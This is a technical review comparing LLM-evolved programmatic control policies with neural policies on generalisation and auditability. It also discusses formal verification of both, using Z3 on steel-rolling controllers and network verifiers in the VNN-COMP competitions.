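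*Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* presents MLES, a search that gives a language model pictures as well as code. After each program runs, MLES draws the path the craft took, and the model, which can read images, checks the drawing for what went wrong before it edits the program. The researchers also tried Car Racing, where the policy receives a small colour image of the track from above and sets the steering, throttle and brake.

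The search made 2,000 requests to GPT-4o-mini. Scoring the resulting programs took 10,000 simulated episodes of Lunar Lander and 8,000 of Car Racing, and PPO trained on the same number. Each method had five runs. Both methods used five landings or four tracks for training and ten new ones for testing.

| Method | Lunar Lander, practice | Lunar Lander, new | Car Racing, practice | Car Racing, new |
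|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written starting program | 0.629 | 0.653 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| EoH (the same kind of search without pictures) | 1.053 | 0.776 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| MLES | 1.090 | 0.819 | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| PPO | 1.032 | 0.846 | 99.2 | 94.5 |

The Car Racing score is the percentage of the track completed. The Lunar Lander score combines reward, fuel use and successful landings, and a score above 1 means every landing was safe. MLES did slightly better than PPO on the practice landings and the new tracks, and slightly worse on the other two measures. The researchers give no spread for the new conditions, so these small differences may be chance. Every trained or evolved policy scored much lower on new landings than on practice ones.

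MLES's model requests for Car Racing cost about 42 cents. The search took six and a half hours, partly because MLES tested programs in parallel, while PPO took more than 32 hours on the same machine. PPO's network had 4.5 million weights.

However, MLES started with a working hand-written program, while PPO started with random weights. The best Lunar Lander program MLES found has much the same structure as the hand-written one, with different constants and one new term. Without a starting program, MLES scored only 0.667 on the practice landings when it used GPT-4o-mini. It scored 1.013 with the newer GPT-5-mini, so the starting program matters less when a better model proposes the changes.

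The researchers improved performance in new conditions simply by running all 16 programs in the final population and letting them vote. This raised the score on new landings from 0.819 to 0.901, higher than PPO's. But an auditor would then have to read 16 programs and work out what happens when they disagree.

### A higher success rate with worse failures

*Code Evolution for Control* tested its method only on Lunar Lander. Its best search made about 200 requests to GPT-4o and used roughly a million simulated steps, the same number as PPO.

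| Policy | Average reward | Episodes with a reward of at least 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved program, 59 lines | 143.6 | 70% |
| PPO, about 10,000 weights | 214 | 60% |

The researchers count an episode as a success if its reward reaches 200. They conclude that the evolved code has superior "reliability in safety-critical metrics", but their own averages suggest otherwise. The program's successes contribute at least 0.7 × 200 = 140 points to its average of 143.6, so its failures average at most 12. If successful episodes averaged 250 for both policies, the failures would average

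$$\frac{143.6 - 0.7\times 250}{0.3} \approx -105 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{214 - 0.6\times 250}{0.4} = 160$$

for the program and PPO respectively. A crash costs 100 points. On these assumptions, many of PPO's failures would be landings that were slow or wasted fuel, while the program's would mostly be crashes. The researchers make a similar point when they write that evolved policies tend to succeed decisively or fail completely. If a crash is much worse than a clumsy landing, PPO may well be the safer choice.

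The difference in success rate is also weakly supported. The search scored each program on ten episodes, and if the success rates come from ten episodes too, the program made only one more successful landing than PPO. The researchers averaged their shorter searches over five runs but report no spread for this program.

The programs from those shorter searches, which used about 45 requests each, succeeded in only 16% to 40% of episodes. EoH's programs succeeded in 16%, but in the MLES study, where EoH had 2,000 requests and a starting program, it averaged above 1 on the practice landings. How evolved programs compare with neural policies therefore depends heavily on the search budget and starting point.

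Neither study offers strong evidence that people understand the programs. In the MLES study, 20 graduate students with a computer science background reviewed the programs. They said they could understand the code and that the detailed comments were particularly helpful, but nobody checked whether they could predict what the programs would do. The other study's evidence is the programs' line counts and readable thresholds.

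### A program that drives from an image

Raw images should favour neural networks. A Car Racing image contains 27,648 numbers (96 × 96 pixels with three colour values each), too many for a readable program to treat separately. The best MLES program reduces them to one number, the average horizontal position of the track pixels in the middle of the image, and steers towards that position.

This works because the game's images are simple and the researchers' prompt listed the colours of the track, the grass and the car. No such list exists for a photograph of a street. For harder scenes, the MLES researchers suggest that a neural network could process the image and pass its output to readable code. An auditor might then face inputs with no stated meaning, as in the Ms. Pac-Man tree. Small policies can also fail when there are many inputs, even if those inputs aren't raw images, as in Kohler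 and colleagues' results on Seaquest. *Code Evolution for Control* states that its method has yet to be demonstrated on larger inputs and continuous controls.

The printed Car Racing program lets a reader predict some failures. It treats a pixel of any colour as track if its brightness, the highest of its red, green and blue values, is between 60 and 200. By the prompt's figures, brightness is about 102 for the track and 204 for the grass, so the grass is only four units above the upper limit. In an image 2% darker, the grass would drop to 200 and count as track. The program would then find track almost everywhere and steer nearly straight ahead.

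An engineer can tell from one line of code and the list of colours that the program is sensitive to a darker image, and can fix this by making it check colour as well as brightness. A neural policy might be just as sensitive, but the engineer would have to think of testing it on a darker image to find out.

The comments in this program are less reliable than the students' praise suggests. One describes a "gradual increase" in throttle on straights, but the program resets the throttle to zero at every step and then adds 0.05, so the throttle stays at 5% once the car is moving. Another describes reducing the throttle in significant turns, but with the steering at 0.6, the throttle is about 40%, roughly eight times as high as on a straight.

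The program also has a fault that can leave the car stuck when it loses the track. If the middle of the image contains no track, the program brakes fully. A later line, meant to prevent stalling, adds some throttle but leaves the brake fully on, so a car that has stopped facing the grass will stay there. This fault doesn't show in the program's high scores because the car rarely leaves the track, so that line rarely runs.

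The best MLES program for Lunar Lander has a similar hidden weakness. It decides whether to fire the main engine partly from the vertical speed *v*, which is positive when the craft is climbing. Collecting the terms that contain *v* gives

$$0.91v^2 - 0.4v$$

and a higher value makes firing more likely. For a craft falling at speed 1 this is 1.31, which makes sense. For a craft climbing at speed 1 it is 0.51, so the program is more likely to fire than if the craft were hovering, even though firing would make it climb faster. Squaring the speed has removed the difference between up and down. A separate term for height eventually stops the engine, and the craft may seldom climb that fast in normal play, but a tester could try an upward gust near the ground.

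In the excerpt printed in *Code Evolution for Control*, the program checks the craft's falling speed before its tilt. High above the pad, a craft falling faster than 1.0 therefore fires its main engine whatever its tilt. If the craft were upside down, the engine would push it down faster, and the same rule would keep the engine firing. The full program contains extra cases that may prevent this, so an auditor would need to read all 59 lines.

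A program from EoH completed one track with a perfect score, but a drawing of its route showed that it had swerved off the track on the last turn and then made a large correction to get back. MLES found this bad driving without reading the program's code, and engineers can draw the same picture for a neural policy.

### Bin-packing programs on unfamiliar data

The control studies test programs on new landings and tracks much like the old ones. A harder test is to run a program out of distribution, in conditions that differ from those of the search. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) does this for online bin packing, using 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. It compares five hand-designed heuristics, including best fit, with five evolved ones, including c12, c14 and EoH, which also appear in Herrmann and Pallez's study.

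The main measure is how many more bins a heuristic uses than a lower bound, the total size of the items divided by the capacity of a bin. On 5,000 items drawn from the distribution used to evolve c14, it used 0.69% more bins than this bound, and best fit used 4.14% more. Across the benchmark, c14 averaged 113% more and best fit 5.85% more. c14 was the worst of the ten programs on every dataset.

Best fit came first overall and beat or tied with every rival on 10 of the 12 datasets. The evolved heuristic c12 came second, but most of the other evolved heuristics did poorly outside the kind of data they were evolved on. Sim and colleagues did not test a neural policy, so their results show that evolved code can be very specialised but don't show that a network would have done better.

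An engineer could largely have predicted these results for c12 from its code. The program avoids leaving gaps of 8 to 21 units but otherwise accepts any bin with room. The benchmark includes bins with capacities of up to 1.5 million, where such small gaps are rare. With bins this large, the rule about gaps has almost no effect and so can do little harm. c12 nearly always picks the first bin with room, which makes it behave like first fit, a textbook rule that works reasonably well on many kinds of data.

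Predicting c14's failure requires some arithmetic. Suppose bins hold 100 units and every item has size 10. Before the final step, c14's formula gives 110 for an empty bin, 99.1 for a bin with one item and 110.4 for a bin with two. The final step compares each bin with its neighbour in the list. When all the used bins contain two items, the first empty bin after them scores 110.4 − 110 = 0.4 and every other bin scores zero or less, so c14 starts a new bin. The next item goes into that same bin, and then the pattern repeats. Every bin ends up with two items and 80 units of empty space, so c14 uses five times as many bins as necessary.

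An engineer can therefore find a disastrous case without running the program, though running it on 20 small items and looking at the bins would be quicker. Sim and colleagues do not trace c14's poor results to particular items, so this case may explain only some of those results.

The code is more useful for ruling out such a failure. EoC, a heuristic from the EoH project that evolved as code without accompanying plain-language ideas, ends with a line that gives the emptiest bins the lowest possible score. Empty bins are always on the list, so EoC starts a new bin only when an item doesn't fit in any used bin. Two bins can never both end up half full or less, because the items in the later one would have fitted in the earlier one. So on any data, EoC uses at most about twice as many bins as the lower bound. It did best on the benchmark among the heuristics evolved for Weibull items, and came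 fourth overall.

Sim and colleagues also tried retuning the programs' constants with a standard optimizer. Over the whole benchmark, the retuned programs ranged from 2.5% worse to 0.9% better. Retuning also made c12 worse on its own kind of data. On the set with the most items, its excess rose from 2.47% to 5.16%, slightly worse than best fit's 4.94%. The optimizer used only five instances, probably too few to show whether changing the thresholds helped.

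They then evolved new bin-packing instances, all with the same range of item sizes, so that each had a single winning heuristic. On the instances it did not win, c14 came within 10% of the winner only 6% of the time, while c12 and best fit always did. Another FunSearch heuristic came within 1% of the winner more often than any other, at 28%. It had done poorly on the 12 datasets, but the new instances had item sizes matching those it had evolved on. A heuristic can therefore seem robust across hundreds of varied tests when they all share the same narrow range of item sizes.

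### What private tests show

A program can overfit the cases it was scored on, even when new cases come from the same distribution. The contest searches in EvoTrace can be used to test for this because AtCoder judges final entries on private cases that the search never sees. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 searches on those cases and compared each final program with its starting program in rating points, which measure how well an entry would have done in the contest.

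All 30 final programs came from searches that raised the public score, but nine of them did worse than their starting program on the private cases.

| Framework | Searches rescored | Worse on the private cases |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 3 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 3 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 2 |

Pelleriti and colleagues write that two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but by these counts three did. Some losses are trivial, including one of a single rating point, but three exceed 400 points.

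On one problem, OpenEvolve's and ShinkaEvolve's programs both improved on the public cases, but on the private cases OpenEvolve's gained 1,606 points and ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610. On another problem, three of the four frameworks produced programs that lost points. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the problem predicts overfitting better than the framework does.

They found these losses by running the programs and did not trace them to particular lines. A reader would probably not have spotted them, because the contest programs are long and a threshold that suits only the public cases looks the same in the code as one that suits every case. To tell them apart, a reader would have to know what the private cases contain. Holding back some test cases is easier and also works for neural policies.

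### The belief that programs generalize better

None of this fits well with the common belief among researchers that programs perform better than neural networks in new conditions. Much of the evidence for that belief comes from comparisons like Verma and colleagues' 2018 racing experiment. The network was faster on the two training tracks but crashed on all four new ones, while the program finished all four.

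The program also performed better with faulty sensors. When the engine-speed and track-position sensors failed half the time, the program drove 1,976 metres on one track before crashing, while the network drove 21. The result is more impressive because the researchers chose those two sensors knowing that their programs depended on them.

The acceleration program that Verma and colleagues print helps explain the results on new tracks. It uses only two of the 29 sensors, and its target engine speed, on the sensor's own scale, is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. It has no rule for speeding up on a long straight. A reader could predict that the car would be slow, and might guess that a slow car would survive sharper corners. If so, the program's advantage would come from driving slowly, which a network could also learn to do.

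*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* tests this idea as part of a reanalysis of four papers. The researchers retrained the racing network with a different reward. At each moment the network earned

$$\beta v\cos\theta - |v\sin\theta| - v|d|$$

where *v* is the car's speed, *θ* is the angle between the car and the track, and *d* is the car's distance from the centre line. When the car points straight along the track, this comes to *v*(*β* − |*d*|), so driving faster pays only while |*d*| is less than *β*. The original experiments used *β* = 1. The researchers reduced it to 0.5, so speed stopped paying at half the distance from the centre.

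| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 | 10 of those 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 | 9 of those 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 | All 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 | All 4 |

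Lap times are in minutes and seconds. Most cautious networks that learned their training track could also drive the new ones, and those trained on Aalborg were faster than the program on every track. However, more than half of the networks never learned to complete a lap of their training track. Engineers can discard those after one test, but three of the 13 that learned G-Track-1 failed on G-Track-2, and a lap of the training track would not have identified them. The reanalysis does not repeat the test with faulty sensors.

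The researchers conjecture that the original programs would also have failed on new tracks if the search that produced them had been better at maximising the reward. If so, some of the apparent robustness of programs comes from weak optimisation, and stronger searches could reduce it.

#### Giving the network less to look at

Another paper used Karel, a grid world where an agent moves and picks up or puts down markers. The policies were trained on grids of 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 cells and tested on 100 × 100 grids. The programs could check only the cells next to the agent, but one of the networks took the whole grid as input. That network solved small mazes perfectly but scored zero on large ones.

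In the reanalysis, the researchers gave a simple network the same limited view as the programs, plus its own last action. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Program, small grid | Program, large grid | Simple network, small grid | Simple network, large grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top off markers | 0.81 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
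| Mark four corners | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvest markers | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.04 |

A network with a limited view can learn a rule like "follow the right-hand wall", which works in a maze of any size, while one that sees the whole grid can rely on details that happen to correlate with the right action on small grids. The last action matters because a cell halfway up a staircase looks the same whether the agent is climbing or descending.

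An auditor can see which inputs a program uses by reading its code. Engineers choose the inputs a neural policy receives, so an auditor can also read a list of those without understanding the policy's weights.

#### Choosing one policy out of many

The third task in the reanalysis was driving a car out of a parking space. During training the gap between the two parked cars was 12.0 to 13.5 units, and in the test it was 11.0 to 12.0. The researchers tried each policy from 100 starting positions.

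| | 30 programs | 15 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success in training conditions | 26% | 86% |
| Average success with the tighter gap | 16% | 18% |
| Policies that succeeded every time in training conditions | 6% | 40% |
| Policies that succeeded every time with the tighter gap | 6% | 0% |

On average, the networks did slightly better than the programs even with the tighter gap. But engineers deploy only one policy and can pick the best. Two of the 30 programs and six of the networks succeeded from every starting position in training. With the tighter gap, both programs did so again, but none of the networks did. Two programs are a small sample, but this is the best evidence for programs in the reanalysis.

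#### Tasks that need an algorithm

The researchers argue that programs should have their clearest advantage on tasks that need data structures networks struggle to learn, such as a stack or a queue. Their example is finding a path through a sparse maze, where the corridors are wide, so an agent can't just follow a wall. After 21 rounds of evolving programs on 20 × 20 mazes, FunSearch produced breadth-first search. This textbook algorithm keeps a queue of places to explore and searches outwards from the start until it reaches the goal.

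The program solved every test maze, including those of 100 × 100. A network with memory scored 0.09 on the small mazes and 0.11 on the large ones. The program uses breadth-first search, which finds a shortest path on any finite map if one exists, so a reader who recognises the algorithm knows why size makes no difference. Tests on a network could not establish that it would solve mazes nobody had tried.

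However, the comparison is unfair. The paper describes an agent that can sense only nearby cells, but the evolved program reads the whole map and the goal's position before it moves. In their prompt, the researchers told the language model how to get both. They had criticised earlier studies for giving networks and programs different inputs, but their own test has the same problem. They do acknowledge that breadth-first search assumes the agent can jump around the map.

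One line of the program fetches the walls of the whole map, and another looks up the position of the goal. An engineer who read those lines would know that the program could not work on a robot with short-range sensors, however well it had scored.

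## What can be proved about a program, and what about a neural network?

A test shows what a policy does on the inputs tried, while a computer-checked formal proof covers every input in a stated range. FunSearch's developers favoured code partly because neural networks are hard to verify. Since then, researchers have tried to prove properties of a large set of programs written by a language model. Tools for proving properties of neural networks have also improved a great deal.

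### How a solver checks every input

Z3 is a solver, a program that checks whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. To prove that a policy has a property, engineers translate the policy's code into such conditions, then add the allowed range of each input and the opposite of the property. If Z3 finds values that satisfy all these conditions, they give a counterexample, an allowed input for which the property fails. If Z3 shows that no such values exist, the property holds for every allowed input.

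Take a simple rule for a steel mill that rolls a slab thinner in several passes. The slab is *t* millimetres thick, the target is *g*, and the mill can remove at most *L* in one pass. The rule removes

$$r = \min(0.8L,\ t-g)$$

and the property is that it never removes more than *t* − *g*, which would leave the slab too thin. Z3 looks for a case where *r* is greater than *t* − *g*. If 0.8*L* is the smaller of the two amounts, then *r* equals 0.8*L*, which is at most *t* − *g*. Otherwise *r* equals *t* − *g*. Neither case allows a violation, so the property holds for every slab, although nobody has tested one. If the programmer had typed "max" instead of "min", Z3 could have returned a 12 mm slab with a 10 mm target and a 30 mm limit, from which the rule would try to remove 24 mm.

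Each branch of an if-statement adds a case in the same way. Z3 can also compare two copies of a program. To check that a controller never sets a higher speed when the force on the rollers is higher, engineers give both copies the same inputs except for the force. They then use Z3 to check whether the copy with the higher force can return the higher speed.

### Three safety proofs for 174 controllers

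*From Language Models to Control Policies* applies this method to hot rolling, in which a mill squeezes a heated slab. Before each pass, a controller decides how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. It reads ten numbers, including the slab's thickness and temperature, the size of the grains in the steel, and the rolling force. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the controllers in Python and revised them using feedback from a physics simulator. The best one scored 55.5 on the eight scenarios used in the search, compared with 41.0 for a simple hand-written controller. The researchers did not compare it with a neural policy.

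They audited 174 controllers, 18 from the search that found the best one and 156 from a series of restarted searches. The audit has five layers:

1. Twenty-nine checks of the code's structure look for problems such as forbidden imports and divisions that could fail.
2. A range analysis follows the inputs through the arithmetic. If the thickness is between 5 and 110 mm and the target between 5 and 15 mm, the difference must be between −10 and 105 mm.
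3. A catalogue lists 11 properties that a sensible controller should have.
4. Z3 tries to prove them.
5. The audit runs the controller on 207 test inputs, 200 random and seven chosen to be awkward, to check what Z3 could not handle.

The audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per controller and at most 0.24 seconds. The table shows how many controllers had each result.

| Property | Proved | Refuted by Z3 | Only tested | Failed a test |
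|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never rolls the slab thinner than the target | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never exceeds the mill's limit for one pass | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never requests a negative reduction | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removes at least as much from a thicker slab | 0 | 0 | 174 | 13 |
| Waits at least as long when the grains are smaller | 98 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Rolls no faster when the force is higher | 45 | 2 | 127 | 0 |
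| Reduction responds to thickness | 0 | 0 | 174 | 0 |
| Waiting time responds to temperature or grain size | 0 | 0 | 174 | 26 |
| Speed responds to force or temperature | 0 | 0 | 174 | 92 |
| Small changes in input cause no sudden jumps | 0 | 0 | 174 | 2 |

The researchers also tested but did not prove the eleventh property, that the same input always gives the same output. Every controller passed. The tests also showed, for example, that more than half the controllers never changed the rolling speed in response to force or temperature.

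The proofs apply only when a controller finishes its calculation normally. The audit relied on tests to check that controllers did not crash and that their outputs stayed in range. Some controllers later crashed when the mill's limit was 60 mm, outside the 20 to 50 mm that the audit covered.

The three safety proofs depend on very little of the controllers' code. Before each pass, the simulator gives the controller a mask, a list of the actions it may choose. The mask allows a reduction *r* only if

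$$0 \le r \le \min(L,\ 0.7t,\ t-g)$$

A reduction that satisfies this condition can't be negative, exceed the mill's limit or leave the slab too thin, however the controller chose it. The proofs could not have relied on how the controllers choose reductions, because all 174 use operations on lists of numbers that the translation into Z3 cannot handle. The simulator also enforces the mask before every pass.

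None of the 11 properties limits the force or the torque (twisting load) that results from a pass. Over 81 test jobs, the best controller exceeded the force or torque limits 13 times, and the hand-written one four times. To prove that a controller stays within those limits, engineers would also have to model the mill and the steel.

### The controller that passed and then stalled

The best controller produced three warnings and no errors in 65 checks. The researchers then tried it on 42 jobs outside the range of the search, and it failed to finish five, while the hand-written controller failed to finish two.

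One of the five jobs was to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm. The slab reached 5.400015 mm, so 3.400015 mm remained to be removed. The mask works in steps of 0.1 mm, so the largest reduction it allowed was 3.4 mm. The controller has a finishing rule that removes everything left, but only if the remaining amount is no more than the largest allowed reduction. The rule did not apply here because the remaining amount was 0.000015 mm over that limit.

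The controller therefore used another rule, which removes a fraction 1 − *e*<sup>−0.1</sup> of the thickness, or about 9.5%, when the grains are already fine enough. Here that came to 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores reductions under 1 mm, so nothing changed, and the controller repeated the same request until the job ran out of passes. It never rolled the slab too thin, so the safety proofs held.

An engineer who knew about the 1 mm minimum could have found this weakness by reading the printed code. On any slab thinner than about 10 mm, 9.5% of the thickness is less than 1 mm, so once the grains are fine enough, the controller can finish only if its finishing rule applies.

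The 2 mm target was outside the audit's 5 to 15 mm range, but the fault also occurs within that range. With a 5 mm target and a 20 mm limit, the controller can request a reduction of 2.0 mm for a 7.00 mm slab but only 0.7 mm for a 7.05 mm slab. Going by the printed code, the fault occurs only when the slab is under 10 mm, at least 1 mm remains to be removed, and the grains are no larger than their target size. Random inputs from the audit's ranges would meet those conditions about once in 6,000 tries, so 200 of them would have about a 3% chance of including such a case.

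The researchers conclude that the catalogue needs a property about progress. They suggest requiring the controller to request at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mask allows a 1 mm pass. This property would have exposed the fault. They also say Z3 could check it the same way as the safety properties, but that seems optimistic. The mask always allows a reduction of zero, so progress depends on which reduction the controller chooses, and the translation can't capture that choice.

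Another remedy was to use simulation, which had revealed the fault, to try four different controllers on each new job and keep the best result. One set of four finished 41 of the 42 jobs, and another finished all 42.

### Proofs that were false

One of the 11 properties is that the controller should remove at least as much from a thicker slab as from a thinner one. The controller's requests at 7.00 and 7.05 mm violate this property, but an earlier version of the audit had "proved" it for 63 controllers, including this one.

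The error was in the translation from Python to Z3. When the translator reached a line it could not handle, it kept the variable's old value and continued. In the best controller, the old value was a reduction of zero, which the real program replaces with a choice from the mask. Z3 therefore proved the property for a controller that never removes anything. The corrected translator discards any value it can't track, and the audit now proves this property for none of the 174 controllers.

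The check on waiting times had a similar mistake. It compared a fixed formula with itself instead of comparing two copies of the controller, so all 174 controllers passed. The corrected check proves the property for 98 of them. The audit also raised false alarms about 22 controllers because its tests used slightly different masks from the simulator's. The researchers found these defects by running the audit on the whole set, and they conclude that audit tools need to be tested too.

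An auditor can't tell from a report alone whether a proof is false. It can help to test the verification tool on programs with known faults and see whether it finds them, or to run the real program on many inputs and look for any that contradict the proof.

How a program is written also affects how much Z3 can prove about it. In the search that produced the best controller, programs defined helper functions from the seventh round onwards. These can make code easier to read, but the translator can't process them. For the best controller, Z3 proved only the three properties that follow from the mask.

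### How to prove something about a network

A neural network is also a sequence of arithmetic steps. A common kind of unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A solver could treat each unit as an if-statement, but 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of branches, a number with 91 digits.

Network verifiers avoid listing the combinations by calculating bounds on the output over a whole region of inputs. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain how one leading verifier does this. Suppose a tiny network computes

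$$F(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - 0.5x + 0.2$$

and engineers need *F* to be positive for every *x* from −1 to 1. Over that range ReLU(*x*) is at least 0 and −0.5*x* is at least −0.5, so *F* is at least −0.3. This bound doesn't settle the question, because *F* might never actually fall that low.

The verifier can then split the region in two. From −1 to 0, ReLU(*x*) is zero, so *F* is 0.2 − 0.5*x*, which is at least 0.2. From 0 to 1, ReLU(*x*) equals *x*, so *F* is 0.2 + 0.5*x*, which is also at least 0.2. The two halves cover every allowed input, which proves that *F* is never below 0.2. The verifier can also replace ReLU(*x*) with a straight line that never lies above it, such as 0.5*x*. The two terms in *x* then cancel, which gives a lower bound of 0.2 without splitting.

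In a real network, the verifier carries such lines back through the layers from the output to the inputs. It can check tens of thousands of regions at once on a graphics processor. It also searches for counterexamples, and if it runs out of time, it reports that the result is unknown. Splitting works best with few inputs, because halving the range of each input gives 32 regions for five inputs but more than a million for 20.

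Engineers can use the same method to prove that a neural controller makes progress. They need a model of the system it controls and a function *V* that measures how far the system is from its goal. *V* is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. The verifier treats the controller, the model and *V* as one large formula and tries to prove that at every step

$$V(\text{next state}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(\text{current state})$$

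where κ is a number between 0 and 1. If κ is 0.1, *V* falls to less than a tenth of its starting value within 22 steps. It must also prove that the system can't leave the region that the proof covers. The stalled rolling controller would fail any test of this kind, because a system that stays in the same state has the same *V* at the next step.

*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* gives a small example from 2026. A solver called dReal proved that a neural controller will bring an iron ball to a chosen height and keep it there, provided the ball starts close enough. How far the proof can be relied on in practice depends on how accurately the model describes the real system. Such a model is much harder to write for a data-centre scheduler, where the next state depends on which jobs arrive.

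### What network verifiers could do by 2026

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, measures how well these tools work. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses 15 times as many for a wrong answer. In 2025, eight teams entered and the main track had 16 sets of questions (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A year later there were eleven teams and 24 sets.

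*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, won the competition. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. The table shows its results on some of the sets.

| Task of the networks | Weights | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
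|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | Advice stays acceptable over a range of encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Stabilising a simulated drone | 275 | *V* keeps falling | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Database lookups and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | Error stays bounded, or output rises with input | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifying photographs | 138 million | Label survives small changes to pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
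| Classifying photographs with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label survives small changes to pixels | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Reading traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Label survives small changes to pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The aircraft networks show how much verifiers have improved. Each question originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question. These networks are about the size of Decima, the neural scheduler, but they have only five inputs. Decima has more inputs when there are more jobs and stages, so the result doesn't show that a verifier could handle Decima as easily.

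A network's size is a poor guide to how strong a guarantee is. The network with 138 million weights passed all 18 tests, but each test covers only small changes to one photograph. In another set, about recognising objects indoors, the properties cover camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. The questions about the drone and the aircraft are more useful to an auditor because they cover whole ranges of physical situations.

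The inputs in these questions also have clear meanings, such as position and speed. But to prove that a policy brakes for pedestrians, an engineer has to define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to write that as a formula. Code has the same problem when its inputs come from a neural network, as in the Ms. Pac-Man tree.

Verifiers still fail on many networks. In the competition, α,β-CROWN left 22 of 60 questions unsolved in a set about image classifiers that researchers had trained specifically to be easier to verify. The organisers drew these questions from a full set of 60,000 and included some that α,β-CROWN had already failed to answer within 1,000 seconds. It had run out of time on about 5% of the full set, and on 14% of the questions for one of the networks.

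Eight of the 13 tools also gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Their error counts ranged from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for a new tool with a bug in its output. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Some errors by verification tools may go unnoticed. On the transformer questions, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better at these questions, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The people who compiled the set had removed most of the cases with counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go undetected. The competition includes questions with answers known in advance and others with hidden counterexamples to catch such errors. The rolling audit needed the same kind of check.

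### Turning a network into a tree that a solver can check

Engineers can also fit a simpler policy to a network's behaviour and prove things about that policy. In 2018, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, a method for turning a neural policy into a decision tree. VIPER runs the tree, records what the network would do in each situation the tree reaches, and fits a new tree to all the data collected so far, repeating these steps several times. Fitting the tree only to situations the network encounters doesn't work well, because the tree makes different mistakes and ends up in situations missing from its training data.

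VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a mistake would be costly. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* gives the weight of a situation *s* as

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here *V*(*s*) is the network's expected total reward from state *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected total if it first takes action *a*. The weight is small high above a landing pad, where one wrong burst of the engine may barely reduce the total reward. It is large just above the ground, where the wrong action may cause a crash, so training puts more emphasis on copying the network there.

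A tree of this kind is easy to check because each path applies to a box-shaped region of inputs. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a lander ever pushes itself downwards when it is close to the ground. A checker can look at each path that ends in that action and see whether its region includes a low height. A tree with 127 tests has 128 paths, so this takes at most 128 simple comparisons. A proof about what happens over many steps still needs a model of the lander.

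The VIPER researchers compared verification times for trees and networks, and treated the trees' shorter times as evidence that trees are easier to interpret. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* criticises this comparison because trees and networks need different verification software, which may account for part of the difference in times.

That critique reports verification times only for small neural networks. For each task, it used 500 random questions about whether a policy could take certain actions in certain situations, and timed the cases where the answer was no. Verification time rose steeply with network size, which fits an earlier claim of exponential growth. But answers to random questions are little evidence of safety, and the critique acknowledges that designing questions to cover all the risks is an unsolved problem. The results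 also don't show how networks compare with trees or evolved programs.

A proof about a tree doesn't apply to the network it imitates, so engineers have to deploy the tree and accept any loss of performance. A plain tree may be easier to verify than an evolved program, since it contains no helper functions or list operations that a translator could translate incorrectly.

### Limits around the policy

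The three properties that Z3 proved for every rolling controller would also hold for a neural policy, or even for a controller that chose at random. Suppose a network scores each possible reduction. The simulator removes those the mask forbids, and the mill carries out the highest-scoring one left. That reduction can't be negative, exceed the mill's limit or leave the slab too thin, whatever the network's weights are.

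*From Language Models to Control Policies* describes its audit with formal guarantees as an advantage over reinforcement learning, but for the three safety properties, the guarantee comes from the mask. The proofs about waiting time and rolling speed depend on the controllers' own code, and they succeeded for 98 and 45 controllers, respectively. Verifiers can check similar properties of networks, and did so for the database networks. Four tools found counterexamples for all 50 questions in a new set about the monotonicity of the aircraft networks.

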